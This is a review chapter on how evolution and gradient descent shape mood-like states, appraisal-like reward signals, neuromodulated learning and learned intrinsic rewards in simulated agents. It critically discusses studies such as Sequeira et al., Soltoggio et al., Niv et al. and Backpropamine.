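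The two versions also produced different moods. Under competition, in populations where hunger pushed mood strongly in one direction, that direction tended to lead to larger bites, so hungry agents ate more. Under punishment this link disappeared. Agents instead ate more when they had been gaining energy and less when they had been losing it. Eating less while losing energy makes sense in this world because an agent that loses energy has often just been punished for eating too much. Agents also ate less when they saw others being punished.

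Anagnou and colleagues summarise the contrast as "bad mood, consume more" under competition and "bad mood, consume less" under punishment. The change in behaviour is real, but the reversal depends partly on how we label mood. Nothing in the model makes a positive value of $M$ a good mood, and the agents would behave exactly as before if we reversed the sign of every weight leading into and out of mood. For their later tests, Anagnou and colleagues define good mood as the direction in which a gain in energy pushes $M$. By that definition, agents under competition also ate slightly more in a good mood. They count as eating more in a bad mood only if we classify hunger as bad.

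Anagnou and colleagues also tested the effect of mood directly by adding 200 units of good mood to every agent at intervals. On average, agents from the punishment version then ate more and punished more, though some populations reacted the other way. So the evolved mood weights do affect behaviour in these agents. To find out whether the link between mood and behaviour helped agents reproduce, researchers would have to remove it in some agents and compare how many descendants those agents and the others left.

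The benefits for the group are less clear. Populations under competition grew while food was plentiful and collapsed when it ran short. Some populations under punishment avoided this, but Anagnou and colleagues made the comparison using only runs that had evolved heavy punishment and saved energy. Those populations also stayed very small because punishment was so damaging, and a small population is less likely to exhaust its food, whatever its moods.

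### Whether the names add anything

A sceptic could describe all these experiments without emotion words, saying that the hunger agents have a variable food gain and the punished agents have a decaying sum of signals. The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained long ago that AI researchers gave parts of their programs impressive names that assumed what the programs were supposed to show. Scheutz (2004), in *How to Determine the Utility of Emotions*, agrees and gives the example of an agent that entered a state called "surprise" whenever there was a loud noise. Surprise in people involves a failed prediction, so "startle" would have been a better name.

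In reply, Scheutz defines the state by its causes and effects, builds agents with and without it, and measures the difference in performance. If the state makes no difference, it is only a label. The comparison should include the energy used to run the extra component, since a brain uses energy.

The hunger agents passed such tests easily, but the evidence for a benefit from anger is weaker. Scheutz also compared agents that became more likely to fight after repeated collisions, a state he calls anger, with agents that lacked this state. At the best combination of settings, more of the angry agents survived, but a difference that large would arise by chance almost 9 percent of the time. The evidence is weaker still because this was the best result from many combinations.

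Suppose an experimenter evolves simulated robots that must choose between eating and escaping from a predator, and gives some of them extra network units labelled an "emotional circuit". If those robots reach higher fitness, the circuit may be helping them decide which activity matters more at a given moment. However, the improvement could also come from having more connections for selection to adjust. The result would support the emotional explanation only if an equally large group of ordinary units helped less.

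Even if removing a state clearly hurts performance, that shows only that the state is useful. A better distance sensor would pass the same test without being an emotion. The state's name should depend on what it responds to and what it changes. "Hunger" is a reasonable name, at least on a functional definition, for a state that low energy produces and that makes food more attractive. "Good mood" is harder to justify as a name for a number whose sign is arbitrary.

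Measuring the loss also shows what a state does now, whereas its etiological function depends on why it spread. Scheutz and Sloman's mixed groups come close to showing both, because the competing agents differed only in whether they had hunger, and they lived under the same rules of birth and death as the populations in which hunger later evolved.

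## Evolved signals that resemble emotional appraisals

In most of the simulations so far, the experimenters wrote the formula for a reward or a mood, and selection set its weights. Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2016), in *Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, let selection build the formula as well. The most successful agents had rewards based on quantities such as familiarity and predictability, which resemble the evaluations in a leading psychological theory of emotion.

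### Appraisal theory

Appraisal theorists hold that emotions come from evaluations of events, called *appraisals*. An appraisal concerns a general question, such as whether an event is new, pleasant in itself or relevant to one's goals, or whether one can cope with it. Different patterns of answers produce different emotions.

Suppose several tenants get the same letter announcing a large rent increase. The news is unexpected, unpleasant and relevant to their plans, but they appraise it differently in other ways. A tenant who blames the landlord and expects to win a dispute will probably be angry. One who sees no way to resist may be sad, and one who doesn't know whether eviction will follow may be afraid.

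Other psychologists start from a small set of basic emotions, such as fear and joy, or place every emotion on a few scales, usually including how pleasant it is and how aroused the person is. Moerland and colleagues think appraisal theories describe the structure of emotions well but don't easily explain where appraisals come from or how they relate to evolution. An evolutionary search could help explain this, because if appraisals are useful to almost any learner with limited senses, selection might produce something like them even when nobody designed the search to do so.

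### How two formulas recombine

*Genetic programming* is a kind of evolutionary algorithm in which the genotype is a formula or a program. The computer stores each formula as a tree of operations, so it can replace a branch with one from another formula and still have a valid formula.

For example, let $f$ be the value of any prey an agent has just caught, $d$ its estimated distance from a goal, $q$ the learned value of its action, and $n$ the number of times it has visited its current location. Two parents might have these reward functions:

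$$f - (0.5 \times d) \qquad\qquad q + (0.1 \times n)$$

Swapping the parts in brackets gives two children:

$$f - (0.1 \times n) \qquad\qquad q + (0.5 \times d)$$

The child on the left gets points for prey and loses a tenth of a point for each visit to its current location. Catching a prey worth 1 point in a place it has visited 20 times gives it a reward of −1, while visiting an empty place for the first time gives it −0.1. It will therefore tend to explore. The child on the right gets more points the further it is from its goal, so it will probably catch few prey. If the program selects agents by the prey they catch, the left child's reward formula is more likely to survive.

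Neither parent had a reward for exploring. The visit count even attracted one of them to familiar places, but it steers the child away from such places because a minus sign now precedes it. Mutation can make further changes, such as replacing 0.1 with another number or $n$ with another input.

### The search for useful signals

Sequeira and colleagues started with a population of random reward functions, whose possible inputs included the number of visits to a state, the value of an action and the perceived distance to an estimated goal. Each agent learned from its own reward function in a set of grid worlds, and its fitness was the total number of prey it captured. In each generation, the program kept the fittest agents and changed the reward functions of the others by mutation and recombination. This method applies scored selection to the optimal reward problem, using an open-ended set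 of formulas instead of a prepared list.

The agents could perceive only part of what mattered in these worlds. One scenario was a version of the world in which an agent needs both food and water. Another contained a fence that became harder to cross each time the agent crossed it, up to a limit. Rewarding only prey captures would guide an agent poorly here, because two actions may earn the same reward but have different later consequences.

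The researchers then looked for a small set of signals that the winning formulas shared and that did not depend on any particular world. They left out added constants, which had little effect on behaviour. Weighted sums of the remaining signals could reproduce the winning reward functions and reach similar fitness. The five signals are listed here, each with a standard formula for the quantity it measures.

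| Signal | What it measures | Standard formula |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | The external reward the agent expects from an action | $\hat{r}(s,a)$ |
| Value | The long-term reward it expects after that action | $Q(s,a)$ |
| Advantage | How the action compares with the best one available | $Q(s,a) - \max_{a'} Q(s,a')$ |
| Predictability | How likely the action is to lead to a particular state | $\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)$ |
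| Novelty, with reversed sign | How familiar a state is | A number that rises with visits, such as $n(s)$ |

The advantage of the best action is zero, and every other action has a negative advantage. If the best action has a value of 10 and another has a value of 7, the second has an advantage of −3. The last signal is highest in familiar places, so a negative weight on it makes an agent explore. The first signal estimates the external reward that the experimenters were already using to measure success, so the search can have discovered only the other four.

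Sequeira and colleagues then tested the five signals in worlds based on the game Pac-Man, which were much larger and more complex than the foraging worlds. They tried random weights for the signals and found that the combined signals guided learning better than the external reward alone. This shows that the signals are useful outside the worlds in which they evolved, but not that a complete evolved reward function transfers, because the researchers searched for new weights. Their search also included combinations that gave almost all the weight to the external reward and almost none to the other four signals. A thorough search should therefore do at least about as well as the external reward alone, so only the improvement over it is informative.

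### Whether the signals are really like appraisals

The case for a resemblance is that the signals work much like appraisals, even though the program that produced them scored only captured prey and had no information about psychology. The signals evaluate the agent's relation to its surroundings, so they apply in any world. For example, an agent can register that a place is familiar whether it is a meadow or a maze. Sequeira and colleagues also point out that appraisals in nature, like these signals, are useful in many environments and add to the information the senses provide.

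They compared the signals with a list of appraisal dimensions by the psychologists Phoebe Ellsworth and Klaus Scherer: novelty, intrinsic pleasantness, relevance to motives, power and coping, and social dimensions. Most of these could match the signals. Familiarity is the reverse of novelty, and an expected external reward is something like pleasantness. Value and advantage concern progress towards a goal. Predictability might belong with coping, because an agent that can predict the effects of its actions has some control over events. None of the five signals is social, which is unsurprising because the agents forage alone.

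The researchers made this comparison after the search, so a wish to find appraisals could not influence which reward functions won. But this also meant they were not testing a specific prediction that could have failed. They already suspected that appraisals were useful, and they had some freedom in how to simplify the winning formulas and what to call the results. The comparison would have been more convincing if they had written down beforehand which formulas would count as which appraisals.

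Such a list would have been hard to agree on because, as Moerland and colleagues found, researchers have turned the same appraisal into very different calculations. Some measure novelty by how few times an agent has visited a state, others by the time since its last visit or by how improbable the latest event was. Control can mean an absence of obstacles, a high rate of success or a short distance to a more valuable state. Some appraisal theorists also divide novelty into familiarity, suddenness and predictability, so the "predictability" signal could count as novelty instead of coping. With this many acceptable definitions, most statistics that a learning agent keeps will resemble some appraisal.

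The inputs to the search also made a match with emotional appraisals more likely. A visit count is already close to a measure of novelty, and the learned value of an action already measures how well it serves the agent's goals. A measure of novelty that emerged from raw sensor readings would have been more surprising.

However, the search did more than return its inputs. Distance to a goal was one of them, and the same researchers had used it in earlier work to represent relevance to motives, but it is not among the five signals that emerged. We could measure how much the inputs contributed to the resemblance by generating random formulas from them and asking psychologists to match these formulas to appraisals, without telling them which ones had been selected. If they matched the unselected formulas to appraisals as often as the selected ones, the resemblance would come from the inputs and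 not from selection.

A quantity can be both a learning heuristic and an appraisal, because if animals and programs face similar problems, they may well benefit from similar solutions. The complaint that emotion words add nothing to the description of a program still applies here too. Moerland and colleagues note that appraisals resemble many general-purpose heuristics from research on planning, including some with no clear psychological meaning, and researchers in reinforcement learning already call a novelty bonus "optimism in the face of uncertainty".

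### Other theories that fit the same signals

The five signals also fit theories of emotion that do not mention appraisals. In a theory that places emotions on scales of pleasantness and arousal, the fitness, value and advantage signals could measure pleasantness, while novelty and unpredictability could raise arousal. *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* (Hoey and MacKinnon, 2019) discusses accounts that associate negative feelings with uncertainty, and predictability would be the central signal in those accounts. Some other computer models treat a positive value as hope and a negative one as fear, without any appraisals.

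The signals fit basic emotions less well. None corresponds to anger or disgust, and fear would have to be a combination of signals. So the results favour theories with a few general dimensions over theories with a fixed list of emotions, but they don't favour appraisal theory in particular.

They also lack something that appraisal theorists consider essential. The tenant's anger and sadness come from different patterns of appraisals, but the agent adds its signals together:

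$$r = \phi_1\zeta_1 + \phi_2\zeta_2 + \dots$$

Each $\zeta$ is a signal and each $\phi$ is its weight. If two signals both have a weight of 1, readings of 0.8 and 0.2 give the same reward as readings of 0.2 and 0.8. The learning method receives only the total, so it cannot respond differently to a familiar disappointment and an unfamiliar treat with the same total. At best, selection produced components of emotions, without the patterns that are supposed to distinguish one emotion from another.

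### Appraisals chosen by designers

Before they evolved any signals, the same researchers had written some by hand. In *Learning by Appraising* (Sequeira, Melo and Paiva, 2014), they based foraging agents' rewards on four appraisals from psychology and used an optimisation method only to set the appraisals' weights. These agents did better than agents rewarded only for reaching their goals, especially when perception was limited.

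Moerland and colleagues give the group's formula for relevance to motives:

$$\zeta_{\text{relevance}} = \frac{1}{1 + \hat{d}}$$

where $\hat{d}$ is the estimated distance to the goal. The signal is 1 at the goal, 0.5 one step away and 0.1 nine steps away. Moerland and colleagues object that this gives the emotional agents information that the ordinary agents do not have, so part of their success may be due to the extra information and not to the appraisals. The objection is weaker against the Pac-Man test of the evolved signals, which do not include distance to a goal.

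Appraisals with different names can also overlap because of how the designers define them. In the group's hand-written version, a state with few visits scored high on novelty and a state with many visits scored high on control, so the two appraisals were largely opposite readings of the same count. A person can find a situation, such as a first drive in a hired car, both new and controllable, but these agents would rarely register both.

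Designers still supply much of the structure in recent work. In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), agents explore a grid world with fruit trees and batteries. The designers fixed three objectives: achievement, energy and safety. They trained a controller to act well for any set of priorities among the three, then froze it. A second network learned by reinforcement to choose the priorities in each state so that the agent would survive longer.

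The controller picks the action with the highest weighted total. Suppose picking fruit is worth 5 for achievement and −1 for energy, charging is worth 4 for energy, and neither affects safety. With priorities of 0.6 for achievement and 0.3 for energy, fruit scores 2.7 and charging 1.2, so the agent picks fruit. If the priorities change to 0.2 and 0.7, fruit scores 0.3 and charging 2.8, so the agent charges.

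The trained network outperformed both fixed priorities and the handwritten rules that Liu and colleagues tested. Its priorities lasted for a time and changed when conditions did. For instance, achievement could take precedence over energy once there was no more energy to collect. These priorities are closer to an affective control state than the evolved signals are, because they can directly change how the agent chooses among all its actions.

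Liu and colleagues call the priorities "emotional preferences" but do not claim that the agents have feelings or a full set of human emotions. They base the design on a theory that explains emotions by competition between goals, but argue that the network also fits evolutionary, network and appraisal theories. Fitting so many rival theories provides little support for any one of them, which is another reason to be cautious about matches that researchers make after building a system.

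The claimed match with evolutionary theories relies on comparing training the network for survival to natural selection. But reinforcement learning adjusts a single network, and no agent has parents or offspring. Under the usual meaning of selection, the system was therefore trained rather than evolved, even though its training goal was survival.

The 2014 agents did better with four appraisals chosen by the researchers than with none, but those appraisals were never tested against other kinds of information. In the later evolutionary search, reward functions resembling appraisals competed with everything else the program could build from the same inputs, and they spread because agents that used them caught more prey. That history could matter to whether the signals have functions, but it applies only to the foraging agents, because the Pac-Man agents got their signals directly from the researchers.

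## Evolved neuromodulation of learning

In the simulations described so far, the experimenters chose how any learning agents learned, and selection determined what those agents found rewarding. Selection can also shape how agents learn. In some experiments, networks evolved neurons that turn learning on or off, or reverse it, in other parts of the network. Researchers call this neuromodulation, after the brain's use of chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin to change how neurons respond and learn. Some drugs for depression act on serotonin, so neuromodulation seems to offer a closer link to emotion than a reward function does.

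### Hebbian and modulated learning

A neural network stores what it has learned in the weights of its connections. Under *Hebbian plasticity*, a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. The change depends only on those two neurons, regardless of whether the agent's action had a good result. An agent that turned left and found food could strengthen the same connections as one that turned left and found nothing.

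Modulated plasticity adds a signal from a third neuron. Soltoggio, Bullinaria and colleagues (2008), in *Evolutionary Advantages of Neuromodulated Plasticity in Dynamic, Reward-based Scenarios*, used the rule

$$\Delta w = \tanh\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)\,\eta\left(A\,xy + B\,x + C\,y + D\right)$$

Here $\Delta w$ is the change in a connection's weight, $x$ is the output of the sending neuron and $y$ is the output of the receiving neuron. The learning rate $\eta$ and the constants $A$ to $D$ are inherited. The term $A\,xy$ is the Hebbian part. The receiving neuron gets a total signal $m$ from modulating neurons, which $\tanh$ maps to the range from −1 to 1.

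Suppose $A$ is 1, the other constants are 0 and $\eta$ is 0.5. If the sending neuron's output is 0.8 and the receiving neuron's is 0.5, the local part of the rule gives 0.2. The modulating signal then determines what happens to a connection with a weight of 1:

| Modulating signal $m$ | Multiplier | Change in weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (on) | 0.76 | +0.15 | 1.15 |
| 0 (off) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
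| −2 (negative) | −0.76 | −0.15 | 0.85 |

If the signal is positive after a success and negative after a failure, the network tends to repeat what worked and drop what didn't. If the signal is zero the rest of the time, the network also keeps what it has learned between these events.

### Mazes in which the reward moves

Soltoggio and colleagues evolved networks to control agents in a T-shaped maze. The agent walks to the junction, turns left or right, collects a reward of 1.0 at one end or 0.2 at the other, and returns home. It makes 100 trips in its life, and the larger reward moves after about 50. In a harder maze, with two junctions in a row and four ends, the agent makes 200 trips. Agents lose points for crashing or failing to get home, so they also have to learn the way back.

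The fitness score used for selection was the total reward. Mutation could change the starting weights and the learning rule, and could add or delete neurons of either type. The researchers compared modulated networks with networks whose weights never changed and networks in which learning was always on. They ran evolution 50 times for each kind of network and tested the best network from each run in 100 new lifetimes.

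Both kinds of learning network did far better than those with fixed weights. Modulation gave only a small advantage in the simple maze but a considerable one in the harder maze, where modulated networks scored close to the maximum. A successful agent tried the four ends until it found the large reward, kept returning there, and began searching again when the reward moved.

Modulating neurons outnumbered standard neurons even in runs where they had no effect, because mutation kept adding them, so their presence alone does not show that selection favoured them. Soltoggio and colleagues therefore continued evolution for another thousand generations with mutations that could delete neurons but not add them. Modulating neurons disappeared where they had no effect, but about two per network remained where they could influence learning. This is good evidence that selection kept them for their effect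 on learning.

The researchers also switched off modulation in successful networks. The agents could still follow corridors without extra crashes, but none could learn where the large reward was, and most could turn in only one direction. This is limited evidence that modulation is useful because, as Parussel (2006) notes in *A bottom-up approach to emulating emotions using neuromodulation in agents*, removing a part that an agent relies on will inevitably make the part look useful. A fairer test compares agents that evolved with the part to agents that evolved without it, as the main experiment did.

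The evolved learning rules were not always Hebbian. In one network that solved the harder maze, $A$, $B$ and $D$ were all zero, so changes in a connection depended only on the receiving neuron and the modulating signal. The learning rate was so high that a single update could exceed the largest possible initial weight. Learning in this network may therefore have been an abrupt switch rather than a gradual change.

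Simpler tasks may not need modulating neurons. Lin and Chen (2026), in *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity*, multiplied the Hebbian weight change directly by the reward. Evolution shaped the structure of their networks, and this rule adjusted the weights during each lifetime. On four standard control tasks, including balancing a pole and walking on two legs, the method reached higher final fitness than evolution without learning. The experimenters chose reward to control learning, whereas the maze networks had to evolve a way to turn a reward input into a useful signal.

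Selection can also tune learning that has no modulating signal. *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) let a single learning rate evolve along with the instructions for growing a network. On one control task, the rate was negative in 18 of 30 runs, close to what chance would produce, but its size usually stayed within the range that had worked well in earlier tests. This rate is fixed for the agent's whole life, whereas a modulating neuron can change the rate from moment to moment.

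### Bees that avoid uncertain flowers

An earlier experiment produced both modulated learning and a behaviour that selection had not favoured. In *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002) simulated bees that make 100 flights over a field of blue and yellow flowers. Every flower of one colour holds 0.7 microlitres of nectar. One in five flowers of the other colour holds 1 microlitre, and the rest are empty. The colours swap roles at a random point in the middle half of the bee's life, so a bee cannot rely on an inherited preference for one colour.

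A single neuron guides the bee's flight. It adds up weighted information about the colours in view, and the higher its output, the more likely the bee is to keep its heading. Genes set the starting weights and the learning rule, whose local part is the same as in the maze experiments. Four more genes can make learning in one part of the network depend on activity in another. Over 500 generations, the program selected bees by how much nectar they gathered.

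Useful learning evolved in five of the ten runs. In all five, the reward input controlled learning about colours, so the weights changed only when the bee landed. This modulation is simpler than that in the mazes because learning is either on or off. Eight genes had to be right at nearly the same time, and bees with one or two wrong did badly, which may explain why the other five runs failed.

When a bee lands, its guiding neuron computes the difference between the nectar it finds, $R$, and the amount it expects from that colour, $W$. In its simplest form, the learning rule is then

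$$\Delta W = \eta\,(R - W)$$

The evolved learning rate was about 0.8, so the latest flower counted far more than all the earlier ones together.

Niv and colleagues then tested the bees in a field where every blue flower held 0.5 microlitres, half of the yellow ones held 1, and the rest were empty. The average was the same for both colours, but the bees clearly preferred blue. Suppose a bee expects 0.5 from each colour and lands on an empty yellow flower. Its expectation of yellow falls to 0.1, so it mostly visits blue flowers and has few chances to correct this low estimate. If it finds a full yellow flower, its expectation rises to 0.82 and it goes back to yellow, but the next empty one lowers the expectation to 0.16. An empty yellow flower therefore affects the bee's choices for longer than a full one does.

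Real bumblebees made about 85 percent of their visits to the constant flowers in a similar test. The simulated bees lack the utility function that researchers had usually used to explain such choices, in which each extra drop of nectar is worth less than the last. Niv and colleagues also proved, under fairly mild assumptions, that any bee learning by the simple rule will visit the variable flowers less than half the time, and that faster learning makes it avoid them more.

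Niv and colleagues also evolved new populations in a world where every flower of a given colour held the same amount of nectar. They did this because the constant flowers had also been the better ones while the original bees were evolving, so selection might have favoured a liking for constancy. The new bees also avoided variable flowers the first time they met them. Their ancestors had never faced such a choice, so avoiding risk could not have helped them reproduce. The avoidance was a by-product of fast learning. No part of the bees had evolved specifically to produce it, though an observer might describe them as anxious about uncertainty.

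The learning rule could also produce something like a mood. If the constant $C$ is positive, a disappointing blue flower lowers the bee's expectations of yellow ones too. But the average value of $C$ was positive in three of the successful runs and negative in the other two, which is little evidence that selection favoured this effect.

### Broadcast signals and emotion

In brains, neuromodulation may control several aspects of learning at once. In 2002 Kenji Doya, who later worked on the prey simulations, proposed that each of four chemicals carries or regulates a different quantity in reinforcement learning. OIST's *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, from the Okinawa institute where Doya works, sets out the proposal:

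| Chemical | Quantity | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Prediction error | The action just taken becomes more likely |
| Serotonin | Discount on future rewards, $\gamma$ | Distant rewards count for more |
| Noradrenaline | Consistency of choice, $\beta$ | The agent explores less |
| Acetylcholine | Learning rate, $\alpha$ | New experience replaces old more quickly |

For example, suppose one action has a learned value of 1 and another has a value of 0. Under a common choice rule, an agent picks the better action 73 percent of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 99 percent of the time when $\beta$ is 5. The simulated prey keep the same discount for life, but an animal that worked as Doya proposed could become more or less patient as its circumstances changed.

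The neurons that make these neuromodulators lie in a few small areas of the brain, but their fibres reach much of the rest. Their signals could therefore change learning, exploration and attention together, as emotions seem to do. For instance, a frightened animal may stop exploring, ignore distant rewards and remember a dangerous place after a single visit.

In later research, the neuromodulators' roles are less distinct than Doya proposed. Activating serotonin neurons makes animals more willing to wait for a reward, but OIST also describes evidence that these neurons help animals switch between choices and adjust how fast they learn. Noradrenaline neurons seem to promote exploitation when they fire in bursts and exploration when they fire steadily. *Catecholaminergic modulation of meta-learning* describes a growing literature in which dopamine and noradrenaline help set the learning rate,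 a role Doya had assigned to acetylcholine.

Parussel used simulated agents to investigate the link between neuromodulation and emotion, but declined to call any part of the agents an emotion. The agents must learn which of ten actions raise or lower their levels of water and energy. In one version, hunger and thirst each raise a modulating signal that excites or inhibits other neurons. These signals mainly affect how active the network is, and other mechanisms do the learning.

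When Parussel ran the agents for much longer than their lifetimes during evolution, only the modulated networks stayed active. Modulated agents did worse when their inputs contained little noise, but their performance fell less as the noise increased. Modulation helped little without other ways of learning.

Parussel suggested from these results that an emotion might be a set of neural functions that proved useful together during evolution and that modulators switch on. For example, prey should keep running after they lose sight of a predator, and a modulator could keep them running. This would give prey the lasting alarm that Kanagawa and Doya's simulation lacks. But Parussel's agents never faced a predator, and those placed in a world with external objects did only somewhat better than agents acting at random. The experiments are compatible with the theory but did not test it.

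### Why modulation is not enough for emotion

The evolved maze networks have little in common with a broadcasting system in a brain. One network that solved the harder maze had two modulating neurons, one standard neuron and an output neuron. Its modulating signals reached only a few connections and affected only learning, so they could not directly change the agent's current behavior. Unlike hunger or mood, such a signal also need not last from one step to the next; in the bees, for example, learning is on for a single step at each landing.

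Even a longer-lasting signal that reached the whole network would not have to be an emotion. In *Multi-Behavioral Evolved Substrates Through Neuromodulation and Activation Selection*, Claret, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) evolved networks with four modulators named after dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine, though they state that the names have no physiological meaning. The modulators change how strongly neurons respond, not how they learn. The experimenters set the modulator levels by hand for each task, and evolution determined how sensitive each neuron was to each modulator.

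The tasks were five logical operations, such as AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. With suitable modulator levels for each task and a different response curve for one of them, a single network learned to perform all five in all 30 runs. When the levels were the same for every task, no run succeeded. The modulators acted on the whole network for as long as a task lasted. But these networks have no body, needs or goals, and nothing good or bad can happen to them, so a useful broadcast signal can evolve even in a system that has nothing to be emotional about.

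This is a problem for the view that emotion is just neuromodulation. A defender could add that the signal must respond to how well the agent is doing, as hunger and thirst do in Parussel's agents. But then emotions would differ from other states largely in what the signal responds to, not in modulation.

### The same mechanism from gradient descent

Evolution is not the only way to produce modulated learning. Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropamine*, trained it by gradient descent. Each adjustable connection in their networks has a fixed part and a part that changes during a lifetime. The changing part, $H$, starts at zero and follows the rule

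$$H \leftarrow H + M\,x\,y$$

where $x$ and $y$ are again the outputs of the two neurons. The network computes the modulating signal $M$ itself, and $M$ can be positive or negative. Between lifetimes, gradient descent adjusts the fixed parts, the strength of each changing part, and the connections that produce $M$. The inner loop is therefore modulated Hebbian learning, as in the mazes, but the outer loop has no parents, offspring or selection.

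A second version handles delayed rewards. Activity leaves a temporary trace at each connection, and the modulating signal determines whether that trace changes the connection's weight. Dopamine seems to work similarly in animals, since it can affect connections that were active up to about a second earlier.

In one test, Miconi and colleagues showed a network pairs drawn from four random patterns. The network had to learn from rewards which pattern was the target and indicate whether each pair contained it. Networks with modulated learning succeeded, while those with unmodulated learning or fixed connections failed. Modulation also helped in a maze with a hidden reward.

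The researchers then trained networks to predict the next word in a text and measured their perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better. Perplexity was 104.3 for an ordinary network, 103.8 with unmodulated learning and 102.5 with the best modulated version. These networks all had the same number of trainable parameters. The improvement was small, but it again shows that modulation can be useful in a task that has no consequences for the network.

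Deep networks that learn a series of tasks tend to get worse at learning new things. To address this, *NeuMoSync* (2026) broadens the modulating signal further with a global mechanism that adjusts the behaviour of neurons according to the input. Training shapes this mechanism along with the rest of the network.

Gradient descent can also find solutions that evolution misses. When Claret and colleagues gave their networks one ordinary response curve for all five tasks, their main evolutionary method never solved more than three of the four cases in one task, even after 1,000 generations. Gradient descent solved all five tasks with the same architecture.

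The trained networks are in one respect more like brains than the evolved maze networks are. In the trained networks, a single signal reaches every adjustable connection in the pattern and maze tasks, whereas the evolved modulating neurons reached only a few. Both kinds of network have modulated learning, so it isn't a reason to think that evolved networks can have emotions and trained ones cannot.

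## Rewards and learning rules learned over many lifetimes

Gradient descent can also shape what an agent finds rewarding. Zheng, Oh and colleagues applied it to the optimal reward problem in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019). Earlier researchers had tackled this problem by trying candidate rewards one at a time. In the 2019 paper, agents learn from an internal reward. A program measures each agent's task performance over its whole lifetime and adjusts the internal reward to improve that performance.

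### Adjusting a reward by gradient descent

These agents have two kinds of reward. The *task reward* expresses what the experimenters want, such as one point for reaching a goal. The *intrinsic reward* is the output of a neural network, and the agent's policy learns only from this second reward. Training works as follows:

1. The program draws a task at random and gives a new agent a random policy.
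2. The agent acts for a few steps, and its learning method makes actions that led to high intrinsic reward more likely.
3. After five such updates, the program calculates how a small change in the reward network would have changed the policy, and how that would have changed the task reward. It adjusts the reward network accordingly.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the lifetime ends. The program then discards the policy, keeps the reward network and starts again with a new agent.

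The calculation in step 3 uses the chain rule:

$$\frac{dG}{d\eta} = \frac{dG}{d\theta} \times \frac{d\theta}{d\eta}$$

Here $\eta$ stands for the parameters of the reward network, $\theta$ for those of the policy, and $G$ for the task reward over the lifetime.

Suppose an agent can go left or right, starts with a 50 percent chance of each, and earns a task reward only for going right. Its intrinsic reward is $\eta$ for going right and zero for going left. If $\eta$ is zero, the agent learns nothing. If $\eta$ were 1, a single learning update might raise its chance of going right to 56 percent. The program can calculate from the learning rule that a higher $\eta$ would lead to more task reward, so it raises $\eta$ without having to try the higher value first. A search by mutation would have to create an agent with a higher $\eta$ and test it.

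A lifetime can include thousands of updates, too many to trace back through, so Zheng and colleagues trained another network to predict the task reward still to come. They ran 64 lifetimes in parallel with one shared reward network and adjusted that network 200,000 times using the average over all 64.

### Curiosity and preparation for change

One of their worlds has four rooms and an invisible goal, which stays in one place throughout a lifetime but moves between lifetimes. An agent makes 200 attempts of up to 100 steps each. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to return to the goal. Agents learned faster from this reward than from the task reward, with or without a standard novelty bonus. That bonus kept drawing agents to unfamiliar places after they had found the goal.

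The best reward in the worm world also included a novelty bonus, but Singh and colleagues had made that bonus one of the options. Zheng and colleagues did not build any measure of novelty into their network, but they gave it a memory and a record of the agent's whole life, including past task rewards. Removing this record made the results much worse.

Another world has three objects, and reaching any of them ends the attempt. In each lifetime, object A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward led new agents to try A and C in their first few attempts and then keep choosing the better one. It always discouraged them from choosing B, which is never worth having. These agents did almost as well as a handwritten strategy that tries A, then C, and then sticks with the better one.

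In a version of this world that changed over time, A and C were worth 1 and −1 and swapped values every 250 attempts. Shortly before a swap, the intrinsic reward for the better object turned negative, although the object was still worth 1. The agent's choices became more varied, and it adapted quickly once the values changed. Agents that learned from the task reward took longer to recover. The swaps came at fixed intervals in every lifetime, so the network could predict them from elapsed time alone.

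The reward network's memory lasts from one attempt to the next, as a mood might, but like other rewards it acts only through learning.

In another test, agents had to pick up a key, worth nothing in itself, before they could open a box. Agents that learned from the task reward never learned to open a box, while those with the learned reward performed nearly as well as possible.

Zheng and colleagues also compared their method with passing on a trained policy that could adapt to new tasks. The policy did better at first because it already encoded how to move around. But when the researchers swapped the agent's left and right controls, and its up and down controls, the inherited policies did badly. New agents could still learn from the intrinsic reward because it depended on where they went, not on which action took them there. The reward also worked for agents that could move diagonally or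 used a different learning method. These results support Rolls's case for inheriting goals instead of actions.

### Learned update rules

A reward function is only one part of a learning method. Other researchers have used the outer loop to shape what an agent predicts and how it learns from those predictions.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) used a neural network as the *update rule*, which determines how an agent changes after each stretch of experience. In each state, the agent outputs probabilities for its actions and 30 other numbers with no assigned meaning. For every step, the update rule takes in the reward, the discount, the probability of the chosen action, whether the episode ended, and the 30 numbers for the current and next states. It returns an adjustment to the action's probability and new targets for the 30 numbers. The rule receives no direct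 information about what the agent senses or which action the agent chose, so it can train agents in very different worlds.

The outer loop adjusted this rule by gradient descent to increase the rewards agents collected. The agents trained in simple worlds, mostly small grids with objects to collect or avoid. In others, the first action determined a reward that arrived only at the end.

The 30 numbers came to act much like a value function. Some were high near rewarding squares and somewhat lower on the squares around them, and a small network could accurately estimate the true values from them. When the researchers supplied ordinary learned values instead, the resulting rule did worse.

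Sequeira and colleagues also included value among the appraisal-like signals they evolved, but they had supplied it as an input to their search. Here, something like value emerged without anyone defining it. The design made this easier, because the rule received the reward, the discount and the predictions for neighbouring states, the same quantities that make up the prediction-error formula.

Agents trained with this rule scored above human level on 14 Atari video games, which are far more complex than the worlds in which the rule was learned. But overall, the rule still performed worse than the best handwritten algorithms.

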